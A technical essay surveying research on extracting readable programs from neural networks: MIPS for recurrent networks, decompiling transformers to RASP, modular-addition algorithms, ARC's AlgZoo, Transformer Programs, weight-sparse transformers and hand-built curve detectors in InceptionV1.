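*You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes* argues that an explanation of a network should compress it and also let a person answer a question about one part of the network by looking at only a small part of the explanation. If compression were the only requirement, a ZIP file of the network's weights would count as some understanding of the network. A ZIP file fails the second requirement because reading something in the middle generally means unpacking what came before it.

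The name comes from coding theory, where a locally decodable code lets someone recover any bit of a message from a few bits of the encoded version, even if some of it is damaged. If the reader may look at only two positions, the length of the encoded message has to grow exponentially with the length of the original. The essay suggests that understanding might face a similar trade-off between being short and being easy to consult. The comparison is loose, because much of the code's extra length comes from having to survive damage. A printed dictionary doesn't have to, so it can be easy to consult without being exponentially long.

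Commenters on the essay disagree about what the ZIP file shows. One suspects that it saves space merely because trained weights roughly follow a bell curve, which the standard number format stores wastefully. Compressing random bell-curve numbers would test this, since they should shrink about as much. Another points out that ZIP finds repetition in the stored numbers but misses what they compute. For example, the four weights 0.588, −0.809, 0.809 and 0.588 rotate a pair of numbers by 54 degrees, so one angle can replace all four. A third asks why the parts of an explanation should correspond to parts of the original file at all, and would instead require that people can reason about each part of the explanation without unpacking the rest.

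The third suggestion fits the examples so far. The summing program with the odd constants and the training recipe for a Go network are both short, but you have to work through all of either one to answer a question about it. The English Resource Grammar is far longer than the summing program, but you can answer a question about one word by reading only its entry and the rules it refers to.

A useful measure would count the pages a person has to read to correctly answer a question about the program's behaviour, such as why it called this photograph a cat. Checking that each line makes sense on its own, as the rules in Cyc do, isn't enough if a line's effect depends on many others. A 10,000-page program that needs three pages of reading per question would be easier to understand than a ten-page program that someone has to run for a month to answer one.

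## Programs extracted from small networks trained on synthetic tasks

Researchers have come closest to turning networks into readable programs on synthetic tasks, which follow an exact rule that their designers know. A short program for such a task usually exists, so the experiments test only whether a network learns one through ordinary training and whether researchers can extract it.

### From a recurrent network to eleven lines of Python

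Michaud and colleagues call their automatic method MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis). It works on recurrent networks, such as the one that learned binary addition.

MIPS first looks for the smallest network that can do the task. Five numbers set a network's shape: the size of the hidden state, the width and depth of the part that updates it, and the width and depth of the part that produces the output. There are about 75 million possible shapes, which MIPS ranks from simple to complicated. It trains five networks of a simple shape from different random starts, then moves up the ranking in growing jumps until one network gets every example in a test batch right. Then it searches back down for the simplest shape that still succeeds.

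The weights of the winning network usually look random, partly because many different sets of weights give the same answers. Suppose the hidden state follows the rule

h_i = W h_{i−1} + V x_i + b.

Multiplying the hidden state by an invertible matrix A rotates, stretches or skews it, but the network's answers stay the same if W becomes AWA⁻¹, V becomes AV, b becomes Ab, and the output part undoes the change. Training produces an arbitrary one of these equivalent networks. MIPS chooses A so that the entries of the hidden state interact as little as possible, then rounds every weight within 0.01 of a whole number.

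Next, MIPS tries to read the hidden states as bits or whole numbers. In the network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded hidden states fall into four tight clusters. Two bits are enough to label four clusters, and in this network the bits turn out to be the digit just written and the carry. MIPS tries all 24 ways of assigning the four bit combinations to the clusters and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. For whole numbers, it checks whether the gaps between hidden states are all multiples of the same number. If the states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, the gaps are multiples of 1.5, so the states can stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5.

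At this point the network amounts to a few small lookup tables, which give the next state and the output for each state and input. MIPS replaces each table with a formula. A table of bits always has a formula made of "and", "or" and "not", and MIPS uses a shorter one if the result depends only on how many of the inputs are 1. For whole numbers it tries a linear formula first and then every formula of up to six symbols. Finally it puts the formulas into a ready-made Python loop. This is the program for binary addition, with more helpful names for the variables:

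```
def f(s, t):
    digit = 0; carry = 0
    answer = []
    for i in range(10):
        c = s[i]; d = t[i]
        next_digit = carry ^ c ^ d
        next_carry = carry + c + d > 1
        digit = next_digit; carry = next_carry
        y = digit
        answer.append(y)
    return answer
```

The symbol ^ gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, so the new digit is 1 when an odd number of the three bits are 1. The program carries a 1 when at least two of the three bits are 1. MIPS names the variables a and b, so a person has to notice that b is the carry.

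A lookup table for the same task would need a ten-bit answer for each of the 2^20 pairs of ten-bit numbers. That is about 10.5 million bits, or 655 of the pages used earlier to compare sizes. The program has about 200 characters, or 1,600 bits, so the table is over 6,000 times as long. Making each number one bit longer would more than quadruple the size of the table, but would only require changing 10 to 11 in the program.

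The layer sizes that Michaud and colleagues list imply that the network has around 30 weights, which take up about 1,000 bits at 32 bits each, so the program is no shorter than the network. The program's advantage is that people can read it and prove things about it. Michaud and colleagues translated it into Dafny, a language with an automatic proof checker, and proved that it adds every pair of ten-bit numbers correctly, apart from dropping a final carry that doesn't fit in ten bits.

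### Where MIPS fails

MIPS produced a perfectly accurate program for 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already discarded any task that their networks didn't learn perfectly, so the other 30 failed only at the extraction step.

The MIPS paper describes two main reasons the method fails. Sometimes the hidden states are too noisy or distorted, so a few entries in the lookup table come out wrong. This happened when the task was to compute the difference between the absolute values of the last two numbers. A person could look past the bad entries and guess the formula, but MIPS needs an exact fit. In other cases the network stores information in a continuous quantity, so there are no clusters to find. This is why MIPS failed when the task was to output the most frequent number in a list.

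Many of the tasks MIPS failed on clearly have short programs. It succeeded on binary addition but failed on addition in bases three to seven, where the same carrying method works. It also failed on the task of finding the largest number seen so far, which takes one short line of Python. A failed extraction is therefore weak evidence against a short program, even for a network whose hidden state is a single number, and there is no reason to expect it to be stronger evidence for an image classifier.

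The successful programs can be more complicated than the task requires. One task is to output 1 when both current bits are 1, a single operation in Python. MIPS's program for it has two memory variables and a formula with six clauses. Two of the clauses never affect the output, and neither does anything the program stores from earlier steps. If the network also stores this useless information, a faithful program should include it, but someone who only wants to know how to do the task would do better to ignore the network.

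### RASP and decompilation

A transformer handles all the words at once, so a loop with a running memory describes it poorly. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed a more suitable programming language, RASP, in 2021. A variable in RASP is a row of values, one for each position in the text. A program can "select", which sets how strongly each position draws on the others, and "aggregate", which averages the values at the selected positions. Together, these operations copy what an attention head does. A third kind of operation changes the value at each position independently of the others, as a transformer's layers of neurons do.

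Other researchers had written a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, went the other way, from transformers that they had trained normally to programs. In their dialect of RASP, aggregating a variable w gives position i the value

v(i) = Σ a_ij w(j), with a_ij = e^{α(i,j)} / Σ e^{α(i,s)},

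where α(i,j) is the score that the selection gives to position j, and the sums run over all positions up to i. This is the formula that real attention heads use, so an exact translation is possible.

The translation starts with two variables, one for the token at each position (here a symbol or a whole number) and one for the position's number. An ordinary transformer adds everything it has computed so far into one list of activations. The translation separates these results again by giving each route through the network its own variable, which makes the program enormous. In a network with four heads per layer, each head makes its own copy of every variable, so 2 variables become 10, and the layer of neurons doubles them to 20. The number grows tenfold with every layer, reaching 2,000 after three layers. Each head in the fourth layer then compares every pair of variables, which takes four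 million lines per head.

The translation is exact only if layer normalisation can be replaced with a fixed rescaling. In layer normalisation, which transformers apply repeatedly, the network rescales its activations by an amount that depends on how spread out they are. Huang and colleagues assume that the replacement is possible, and check in each case whether the network still gives the same answers.

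They then prune the program by attaching an adjustable switch to each part and training the switches to turn off as many parts as possible while keeping the program's answers close to the network's. They begin with large groups of lines, so they never have to write out the full program. Afterwards they try to replace the remaining tables of numbers and functions with primitives from a library, such as "the same token" or "the previous position". If no primitive fits, a person can still inspect which inputs lead to which outputs.

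Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program's match accuracy is at least 90%. For most of the algorithmic tasks, a match means that the program gives the network's answer at every position of the output, so a program that copies a hundred symbols and differs from the network on one of them fails on that input. But the threshold still allows the network's behavior to go unexplained on up to one input in ten.

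The largest reduction came from networks trained to find the most frequent character in a string. A one-layer network translated into a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network into one of 16,201,616. Nearly all of the four-layer network's possible routes were irrelevant to its answers, and after pruning, both networks became the same three-line program. It averages the tokens, which gives each character's share of the string, and picks the character with the largest share.

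Counting lines can make a program look simpler than it is, because a single line may contain a large table. The program extracted for sorting a list of whole numbers, for example, has a table that scores every number against every other. With about 150 possible numbers, the table can have about 22,500 entries. It is still easy to understand because the scores are highest for numbers slightly larger than the current one, which lets the program repeatedly find the next number in order. A fair measure of length would include either the table or a rule that generates it.

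### A program for copying

The program for copying a list shows best what the method can recover. The network receives a list such as 14, 23, 6, 9, followed by a separator, and has to write out the same list. No number appears twice. The program works in three steps:

1. Each position looks at the one just before it and records the token it finds there. The position holding 23 records 14, and the position holding 6 records 23.
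2. The position that is currently writing looks for an earlier position whose recorded token matches its own. If it has just written 14, it finds the position holding 23.
3. It outputs the token at that position, which is 23.

The next round finds 6 in the same way, then 9. Special cases in the tables handle the first number and the end of the list.

This mechanism is called an induction head, and Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic had already described it in language models in 2022. When a text repeats the first half of an unusual name, an induction head finds the name's earlier occurrence and predicts that the second half will follow. Huang and colleagues' method recovered this mechanism automatically and expressed every operation with primitives from the library.

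The program depends on each number appearing only once. If 14 appeared twice, two positions would match in step 2, and the program couldn't determine which one to continue from. For lists in which single symbols repeat but pairs don't, Huang and colleagues found programs that use more context. They found no program for random strings of only two symbols, where long stretches repeat, and even their best network failed completely on long strings.

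### Which networks contain a short program

Huang and colleagues expected to find short programs only in networks that show length generalisation, meaning they still work on inputs longer than any in their training data. A network should do this if it has learned a general rule, but may not if it relies on tricks suited to short inputs. Other researchers had already conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs when the task has a short RASP program. Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150.

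| Task and network | Accuracy up to length 50 | Accuracy at lengths 101–150 | Program extracted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent character, four layers | 100% | 99.7% | Yes |
| Sorting, one layer | 97.8% | 100% | Yes |
| Copying without repeats, two layers | 100% | 99.1% | Yes |
| Copying without repeats, four layers | 100% | 0% | No |
| Parity (is the number of 1s even?) | 93.9% | 63.2% | No |
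| Binary addition | 50.0% | 0% | No |

On eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, at least one network generalised to longer inputs, and the method extracted a program for each of them. It failed on the other three, which were parity, binary addition and copying random strings of two symbols.

They also tried 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. The network has to predict which symbols may come next. For correctly nested brackets at most four deep, the extracted program has four lines. It allows a closing bracket only if there are more opening than closing brackets so far, and allows the string to end only if the numbers are equal. Networks generalised to longer strings for 14 of the languages. Decompilation succeeded for 9 of those 14 and for none of the other three.

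The five exceptions probably reflect limits of the method. The networks were perfect at every length, but their answers changed when Huang and colleagues replaced layer normalisation with a fixed rescaling. One of the failures was for brackets nested at most three deep. The method worked for depths of two, four and twelve, so it seems unlikely that only depth three lacks a short program.

MIPS extracted short programs for binary addition and parity from recurrent networks. A recurrent network can keep the carry, or a single bit that flips with every 1, in its hidden state. A transformer has no hidden state that carries a running value from one position to the next, and Huang and colleagues' transformers didn't learn either task properly. So one kind of network can learn a program of a few lines that another kind doesn't. Showing that a short program for recognising cats exists therefore wouldn't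 show that a given classifier uses it.

The four-layer copying network, however, was perfect on the lengths it was trained on. It may have contained a short program that only worked for short inputs, and the method may have failed because it also had to match the network's erratic answers to long ones. To check this, Huang and colleagues took six networks that were at least 99.4% accurate up to length 50 but did badly on long inputs, and tried to match only their answers to short inputs. This worked for three. It made no difference for the other three, whose circuits stayed complicated even where their answers were nearly perfect.

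These networks did well on new examples of familiar lengths, on tasks that have short programs, yet the method couldn't find a short program in them. This counts against the argument that a network which does well on new examples must have learned a simple rule. The method may have missed something, but most of the networks it had failed on still needed a large share of their connections with the original layer normalisation in place.

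Whether training yields a program also depends on chance. Huang and colleagues trained ten networks for each of the eight tasks, with the same design but different random starts. For finding the most frequent character, all ten gave the same program. For copying without repeats, seven of the ten generalised and gave programs. For counting from one number to another, only one did. The result of eight out of eight comes from choosing the network that generalised best for each task, so it shows that training can produce a short program but is weak evidence of how often it does.

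### Several ways to add on a circle

Even when researchers can read a small network, they may disagree about which algorithm it runs. The best-known case is modular addition. Nanda and colleagues' network, which treats numbers as angles on a circle, puts a and b at angles ka and kb, where k sets how quickly the angle changes from one number to the next. It adds the angles with the identity

cos(ka)cos(kb) − sin(ka)sin(kb) = cos(k(a+b)).

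*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes how the network then rotates the result back by the angle for each possible answer c. The correct answer returns it to zero and gets the highest score.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that very similar networks often do something else. They take the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle, which lies in the direction of half the summed angle. The network then doubles this angle to get the sum. Yip and colleagues write the resulting score for an answer c as

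|cos(k(a−b)/2)| · cos(k(a+b−c)).

The second factor is the same as in the first method, which the paper calls the clock. The first factor appears only in the second method, the pizza. If a and b lie opposite each other on the circle, the point halfway between them is the centre, which has no direction, so every answer scores zero. The network therefore needs several circles with different values of k, so that a pair opposite on one circle is not opposite on another.

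Small networks trained on modular addition can learn either the "clock" or the "pizza" algorithm, both of which represent numbers as points on a circle. Which one a network learns changes sharply with its width or the strength of its attention. Many networks run several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm at once, and some use methods that don't involve circles. So two networks with nearly the same design, the same task and the same accuracy can need different programs to describe them.

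*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. In a pizza network that adds modulo 59, one group of neurons responds to numbers spaced about 59/15 ≈ 3.93 apart, so a neuron that is strongly active for one number is also strongly active for the number four higher or lower. This group narrows the answer to roughly every fourth number. Other groups use other spacings, and only the correct answer fits them all. Neurons in a clock network show the same pattern.

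Both descriptions can be right because they describe the networks at different levels of detail. The more general algorithm covers more networks but leaves more of their behavior unexplained. For example, predicting how a network scores two numbers on opposite sides of a circle requires knowing whether it uses the pizza algorithm.

### Tiny networks that resist explanation

The networks in ARC's AlgZoo have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and ARC has explained only the smallest ones to its own standard. One with 10 weights takes two numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs.

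ARC explained this by looking at the difference between the network's scores for the two positions. If we draw every pair of inputs (x₀, x₁) as a point on a plane, the plane divides into a few wedges, and within each wedge the difference has the form

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁,

with both constants positive. In most of the wedges, it is enough to check which constant is larger to see that the network is always right. In the last two, the constants are equal to within about one part in 2^11. The network is wrong only in the thin slivers between the line where its scores are equal and the line x₀ = x₁. These slivers make up about 1 in 2π × 2^11 of all cases, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate that ARC measured.

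By ARC's surprise accounting, the explanation takes about 40 bits: 14 for the signs and sizes of the weights, 4 for comparing constants, and 22 for the two near-equalities. ARC considers this a full understanding, because training probably had to fix about that many bits to make the network so accurate. But the explanation is close to checking every case, which soon becomes impractical because the number of regions grows exponentially with the network's depth. For the 32-weight network, which handles lists of three numbers, ARC had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases.

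The 432-weight network is too deep for this approach. The parts that ARC did understand are quite elegant. They rely on the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b,

which lets neurons that can only add and cut off at zero keep track of a maximum. One neuron holds the largest number up to the previous step, and another holds how much the newest number raised it. But the approximation errors add up, and ARC couldn't turn its partial account into a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

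MIPS would probably work poorly on these networks too. Their inputs can be any real numbers, so their hidden states need not form clusters, and continuous quantities are one of the two things MIPS can't handle. The activations inside image classifiers and language models are also continuous. They might still represent discrete choices, as the addition network's hidden states do, but we can't assume that they do.

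ARC argues that language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand language models fully should practically have to understand these networks first. This is a persuasive warning about how hard the goal is. It is less clear that the difficulty grows steadily with size, since a large model has room to do a simple task more cleanly than a network with 16 hidden neurons. For example, the program extracted from the four-layer network that found the most frequent character was three lines long, although that network was much larger than any in AlgZoo.

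### What tasks with known rules can show

Michaud and colleagues wrote their list of tasks by hand, choosing ones that a recurrent network should in principle be able to solve. They favoured tasks whose known algorithms use operations such as maximum and absolute value, which suit ReLU. Huang and colleagues took most of their tasks from earlier research on length generalisation and RASP. Before training anything, both groups had good reason to think that a short program existed for each task. Their success rates are therefore not evidence of how likely a task like recognising cats is to have a short program.

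The successes confirm what Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition, that training can produce a short program even when nothing in training rewards readability. Huang and colleagues used ordinary transformers and ordinary training, whereas some researchers build readability in from the start, as with Transformer Programs.

Length generalisation might offer a way around the selection problem, because researchers can measure it without knowing the program. If a network trained on an unfamiliar task kept working far outside its training range, researchers would have reason to look for a short program inside it. It isn't clear what the equivalent of a longer input would be for vision. A classifier trained on photographs could be tested on drawings or unusual camera angles, but no exact rule defines what counts as a cat in those images, and a failure could mean only that the classifier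 had never learned what drawings look like.

A more direct experiment would use tasks whose shortest known programs range from ten lines to ten thousand, to find the length at which extraction stops working. The tasks in these studies are all near the bottom of that range. If extraction failed at a hundred lines, failing to extract a program from an image classifier would be almost no evidence that the classifier doesn't contain one. That failure would be much stronger evidence if extraction still worked at ten thousand lines.

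Huang and colleagues think their method is unlikely to turn a whole language model into a simple RASP program, because the training text contains such varied grammar and knowledge of the world. They hope that language models contain readable sub-programs for particular algorithmic tasks. Induction heads are an encouraging sign, since researchers found them in real language models before this method recovered the same mechanism from a small network. Huang and colleagues leave the search for other sub-programs to future research.

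## Networks trained to be readable from the start

Huang and colleagues could turn ordinary transformers into short programs only when the networks also worked on inputs longer than any in their training data. Other researchers avoid this problem by restricting training so that it produces only networks that convert directly into code or have few enough connections to trace. They can then estimate how much accuracy is lost by making a network readable on a given task by comparing it with an ordinary network trained on the same examples.

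A restricted network may do worse than an ordinary one because no network that meets the restriction can do the task as well, or because a good one exists and training doesn't find it. A better training method would reduce only the second kind of loss, so the measured loss is probably an overestimate. It can also be an underestimate if the ordinary network in the comparison is weak.

### Transformer Programs

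*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) describes a transformer that can be converted into Python. It keeps each result in a separate named variable with a small set of possible values. Most attention heads copy a value from exactly one position, which is called hard attention. A typical rule is "from position 5, look at position 4", and if several positions match, the head takes the nearest. Other heads count matching positions. The layers of neurons become lookup tables with two inputs. At the end, every variable adds learned weights to the scores of the possible answers, and the program outputs the answer with the highest total.

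Ordinary training makes small adjustments, so it can't switch directly from one rule to another. Friedman and colleagues therefore start by having each head read a weighted blend of several variables. They gradually force the weights to concentrate on one variable, then discard the rest and write out the program.

They tried the method on seven synthetic tasks, with inputs of at most 16 symbols for the bracket tasks and 8 for the others.

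| Task | Output symbols right | Lines of Python | Lines after removing unneeded code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a string | 99.8% | 1,893 | 713 |
| Count each symbol's occurrences | 100% | 324 | 160 |
| Count symbols that are equally frequent | 98.4% | 1,309 | 423 |
| Sort | 99.8% | 1,503 | 635 |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 75.7% | 1,880 | 666 |
| Check brackets of one type | 99.3% | 9,975 | 892 |
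| Check brackets of two types | 99.1% | 5,406 | 733 |

These programs are accurate but very long, even for tasks like reversing a string, which takes one line of Python. A smaller sorting program, about 300 lines long, is a collection of rules of thumb. One head looks for a 1 when filling the first places and a 4 when filling later ones, and raises that number's score if it finds it. This works fairly well with only eight places and a handful of numbers.

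When Friedman and colleagues doubled the maximum length and the number of symbols to 16, the programs fell much further behind ordinary transformers, with a gap of over 50% in the hardest case. To find out why, they looked at reversing strings, for which they knew a correct program within the restrictions. Three networks trained from random starts got only about 24% of symbols right. The researchers then set the attention rules and the choice of variables that each part reads by hand, and trained the rest. The three networks reached 99.9%, 99.9% and 80.8%. On this task, at least, most of the shortfall comes from training.

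### Correct symbols and correct answers

A program can get most symbols right and still rarely solve the task. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained new Transformer Programs and counted an answer as correct only if every symbol was right. Their best program for ranking symbols by frequency got 82.9% of symbols right but only 16.5% of answers. For adding one- or two-digit numbers, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%. Better-chosen training examples, larger networks and other changes together raised the share of correct addition answers from 2.7% to 76.3%.

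Replacing mixtures with single rules causes some of the loss in accuracy. Partway through training, one addition network got 90.5% of answers right while it was still blending options, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2%.

Having the code did help Lee and colleagues find and fix a mistake. A program for counting occurrences passed every example in its test set, but an automatic checker found that it answered "six" when the input was seven copies of 4. The code counted the seven copies correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at six because no training example had needed the answer "seven". The researchers added examples with larger counts and retrained five networks, which then answered all 335,922 possible inputs correctly.

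Lee and colleagues had less success with the frequency programs, each of which has over 2,000 lines and 96 attention heads and lookup tables. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but one program gave 4, 4, 1. Without the program's count of 4s, the scores for second place were 15.894 for 3 and 15.797 for 4. The program correctly counted four 4s, but this count lowered the score for 3 by 8.584 and the score for 4 by only 1.445, so 4 won. Lee and colleagues could trace this mistake exactly, but they didn't recover the program's overall method of ranking. A person can read any line, but the answer depends on a sum of many small contributions, much like in an ordinary network.

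### Real text

Friedman and colleagues also trained programs on sentences written by people. In the first task below, the program finds names and labels each as a person, an organisation, a place or something else. The score for this task, F1, combines the share of reported names that are correct with the share of actual names found. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. The simple baselines ignore word order and context.

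| Task | Simple baseline | Ordinary transformer | Transformer Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find names in news (F1) | 66.2 | 70.5 | 76.1 |
| Classify questions by topic | 74.8 | 88.6 | 85.6 |
| Judge whether film reviews are favourable | 77.8 | 77.2 | 77.9 |
| Separate objective from subjective sentences | 92.6 | 92.3 | 93.0 |
| Classify news by topic | 89.6 | 91.7 | 90.8 |

Making the networks readable seems to barely lower their scores here, and it improves them at finding names. But three of the five tasks hardly need a transformer, since counting words does about as well. The ordinary transformers were also small and trained on modest datasets. Networks that first train on large amounts of general text score above 90 at finding names, so the readable networks trail the best available network by much more than the table suggests.

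The name-finding program is mostly a table that describes each of 10,000 words with four variables, each taking one of 32 values. This comes to 20 bits per word, or about 13 pages in total. Some of the groups make sense, such as one containing Australia, France, Spain and England. Another mixes "at" and "In" with "Saturday" and "match", and the program raises the score for a place name when the previous word is in this mixed group. Friedman and colleagues describe programs like this as collections of readable features, with no single algorithm behind them. Their paper gives line counts only for the synthetic tasks.

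### Programs that calculate with numbers

Adaptive Transformer Programs (2025) modifies the original design by making the move from mixtures to single rules smoother. But when Lee and colleagues implemented these changes for frequency ranking, average accuracy on symbols fell from 81.8% to 65.0%.

The Discrete Transformer, which Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Weights to Code*, uses ordinary numbers as its variables. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each small group of neurons turns two numbers into one. The groups are simple enough for an automatic search to find formulas that match them. For the larger of the last two numbers, the extracted code is full of constants such as −2.21 and 0.88, which nearly cancel and leave

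max(x_t, x_{t−1}) = x_{t−1} + ReLU(x_t − x_{t−1}).

This is the same trick that ARC found in its network for finding the second-largest number. The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, compared with 21 for MIPS, the method for recurrent networks. They also closely matched five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS can't handle. But Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express, and they didn't test on real text or images. They also warn that combining information from many positions may take more layers as the input gets longer.

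### Transformers with most weights at zero

A looser restriction lets researchers train something closer to a real language model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers to predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with no limit on the number of nonzero weights and gradually tightened it until only about one weight in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the network from spreading one concept over many neurons.

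Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still did it well. Like Huang and colleagues, they found it by training on-off switches, one for each entry in the model's lists of activations, including each neuron. Switching an entry off fixes it at its average value. They usually required a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

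The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary ones, with few zero weights) that predicted code equally well. Performance on a task dropped sharply when only its circuit was removed, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

Making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, because there are more possible connections to choose from. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues haven't yet kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect anyone to train the most capable models this way.

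The short descriptions cover single behaviours, and a whole model is long even if it is very sparse. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits to record its position and perhaps 16 to record its value. Ten million of them would fill about 17,000 of the pages used earlier to compare sizes.

### A circuit for closing quotation marks

The circuit that chooses the closing quotation mark has 12 nodes (neurons and other activation entries) and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron is active for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Call their outputs at position j d_j and t_j. Much later, an attention head computes approximately

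Σ a_j t_j, with a_j proportional to e^{q·d_j},

where q is a positive constant. The weight a_j is large only at the opening mark, so the sum has the same sign as that mark's t_j. A positive result makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative one with a single mark. In words, the program finds the opening mark and repeats its type.

The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of them. Some parts have the same meaning throughout ordinary Python code, but others don't, so the circuit doesn't fully describe what its components do.

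Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. If this explanation is right, the model should close too few brackets in a very long list, because the same open brackets make up a smaller share of the text and the average falls. Gao and colleagues tested the full model on long lists, with nothing switched off, and it did make this mistake.

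### Later tests of sparse models

Searching for the smallest circuit can produce a misleading one. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy, though the model had never learned this rule. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

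Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. Many of the circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. The failing circuits probably output the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's, which works only for mixed pairs.

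Drori blames the search and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. Drori also set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Using zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have been more faithful. A commenter suggests removing random or deliberately awkward combinations of nodes, so that a circuit can't succeed through removals whose effects happen to cancel out.

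Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights rather than circuits. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python test to identify those places. A weight passed if restoring it only where the test was true undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The test also had to be true in no more than half of all places, and the result had to hold on new text.

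By this standard, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models had a reliable description. The share was 9.6% in Drori's sparse model and 1.5% in a dense model with the same design. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights still have no reliable short description. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

### Connecting readable networks to ordinary ones

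A readable network may do a task differently from the ordinary network that people use, so its program may not explain how the ordinary one works. Zhang and colleagues could even choose how their network found the larger of two numbers. When they removed its neurons, it learned an attention head that copies the larger number instead of calculating the maximum.

Gao and colleagues train a sparse model together with "bridges" to an existing dense one. Before each attention layer and each layer of neurons, one bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another converts them back. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also rewards hybrids, which switch from one model to the other partway through, for matching the dense model's predictions.

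If the bridges work, changing a readable activation in the sparse model should have a predictable effect on the dense one. Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's activation to represent a single mark instead. When they used a bridge to apply this change to the dense model, it became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to mimic a line beginning with "while", made the dense model more likely to end the line with a colon, though the effect was weaker.

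This is a good start, but it covers only two hand-picked activations in a four-layer model. It shows that the dense model stores the type of quotation mark in a form that a simple conversion can reach, but the dense model could still use that information differently from the nine-connection circuit. Dense models of similar ability also make the mistake with long lists, which is separate evidence that the two kinds of model have something in common.

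Bridging a whole frontier model would take too much compute. Gao and colleagues suggest covering only a narrow set of tasks that matter for safety, such as those where a model might deceive people. This could produce a readable account of how a deployed model handles those tasks, but it would leave the rest of the model unexplained.

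## Readable replacements for parts of vision networks

Gao and colleagues' bridges link an ordinary network to a readable one without changing the ordinary network. Other researchers have tried to rewrite parts of the network. In a replacement test, they replace one component with a readable substitute and measure how much performance the network loses. Image classifiers suit this approach because their first layers work almost directly on pixels, so a person can look at a picture and see whether a supposed curve detector is responding to a curve.

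### Curve detectors with weights set by hand

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google published in 2014 and trained on ImageNet. Its neurons are small detectors that it applies at every position in a picture, and researchers count each detector as one neuron however many positions it covers. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, studied a family of neurons that each respond to curves at a particular angle. The network builds them up over its first five layers:

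1. Most neurons in the first layer detect either colour contrasts or edges at a particular angle. The edge neurons nearly always come in pairs with opposite weights, one for a change from dark to light and the other for a change from light to dark.
2. The second layer combines such pairs. Its neurons respond to an edge at a given angle whichever side is darker, and they tolerate small shifts in its position.
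3. The third layer looks at these edges in 3-by-3 neighbourhoods. Edges in a row at the same angle make a line, and edges that turn slightly from one position to the next make a tiny curve.
4. The fourth and fifth layers join short curves into longer ones, and into circles, spirals and S-shapes.

Cammarata and colleagues used these ideas to build curve detectors from scratch, setting the weights by hand. On artificial pictures of curves with a range of angles and radii, the handmade neurons responded much like InceptionV1's own. Building a neuron this way is a harder test of an explanation than naming the neuron after the pictures that activate it, because nobody could choose the weights from a vague account. But photographs also contain fur, shadows and lettering, and the two sets of neurons could respond differently to those. A stricter measure would be the share of photographs that the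 whole classifier still labels correctly with the handmade neurons in place of its own.

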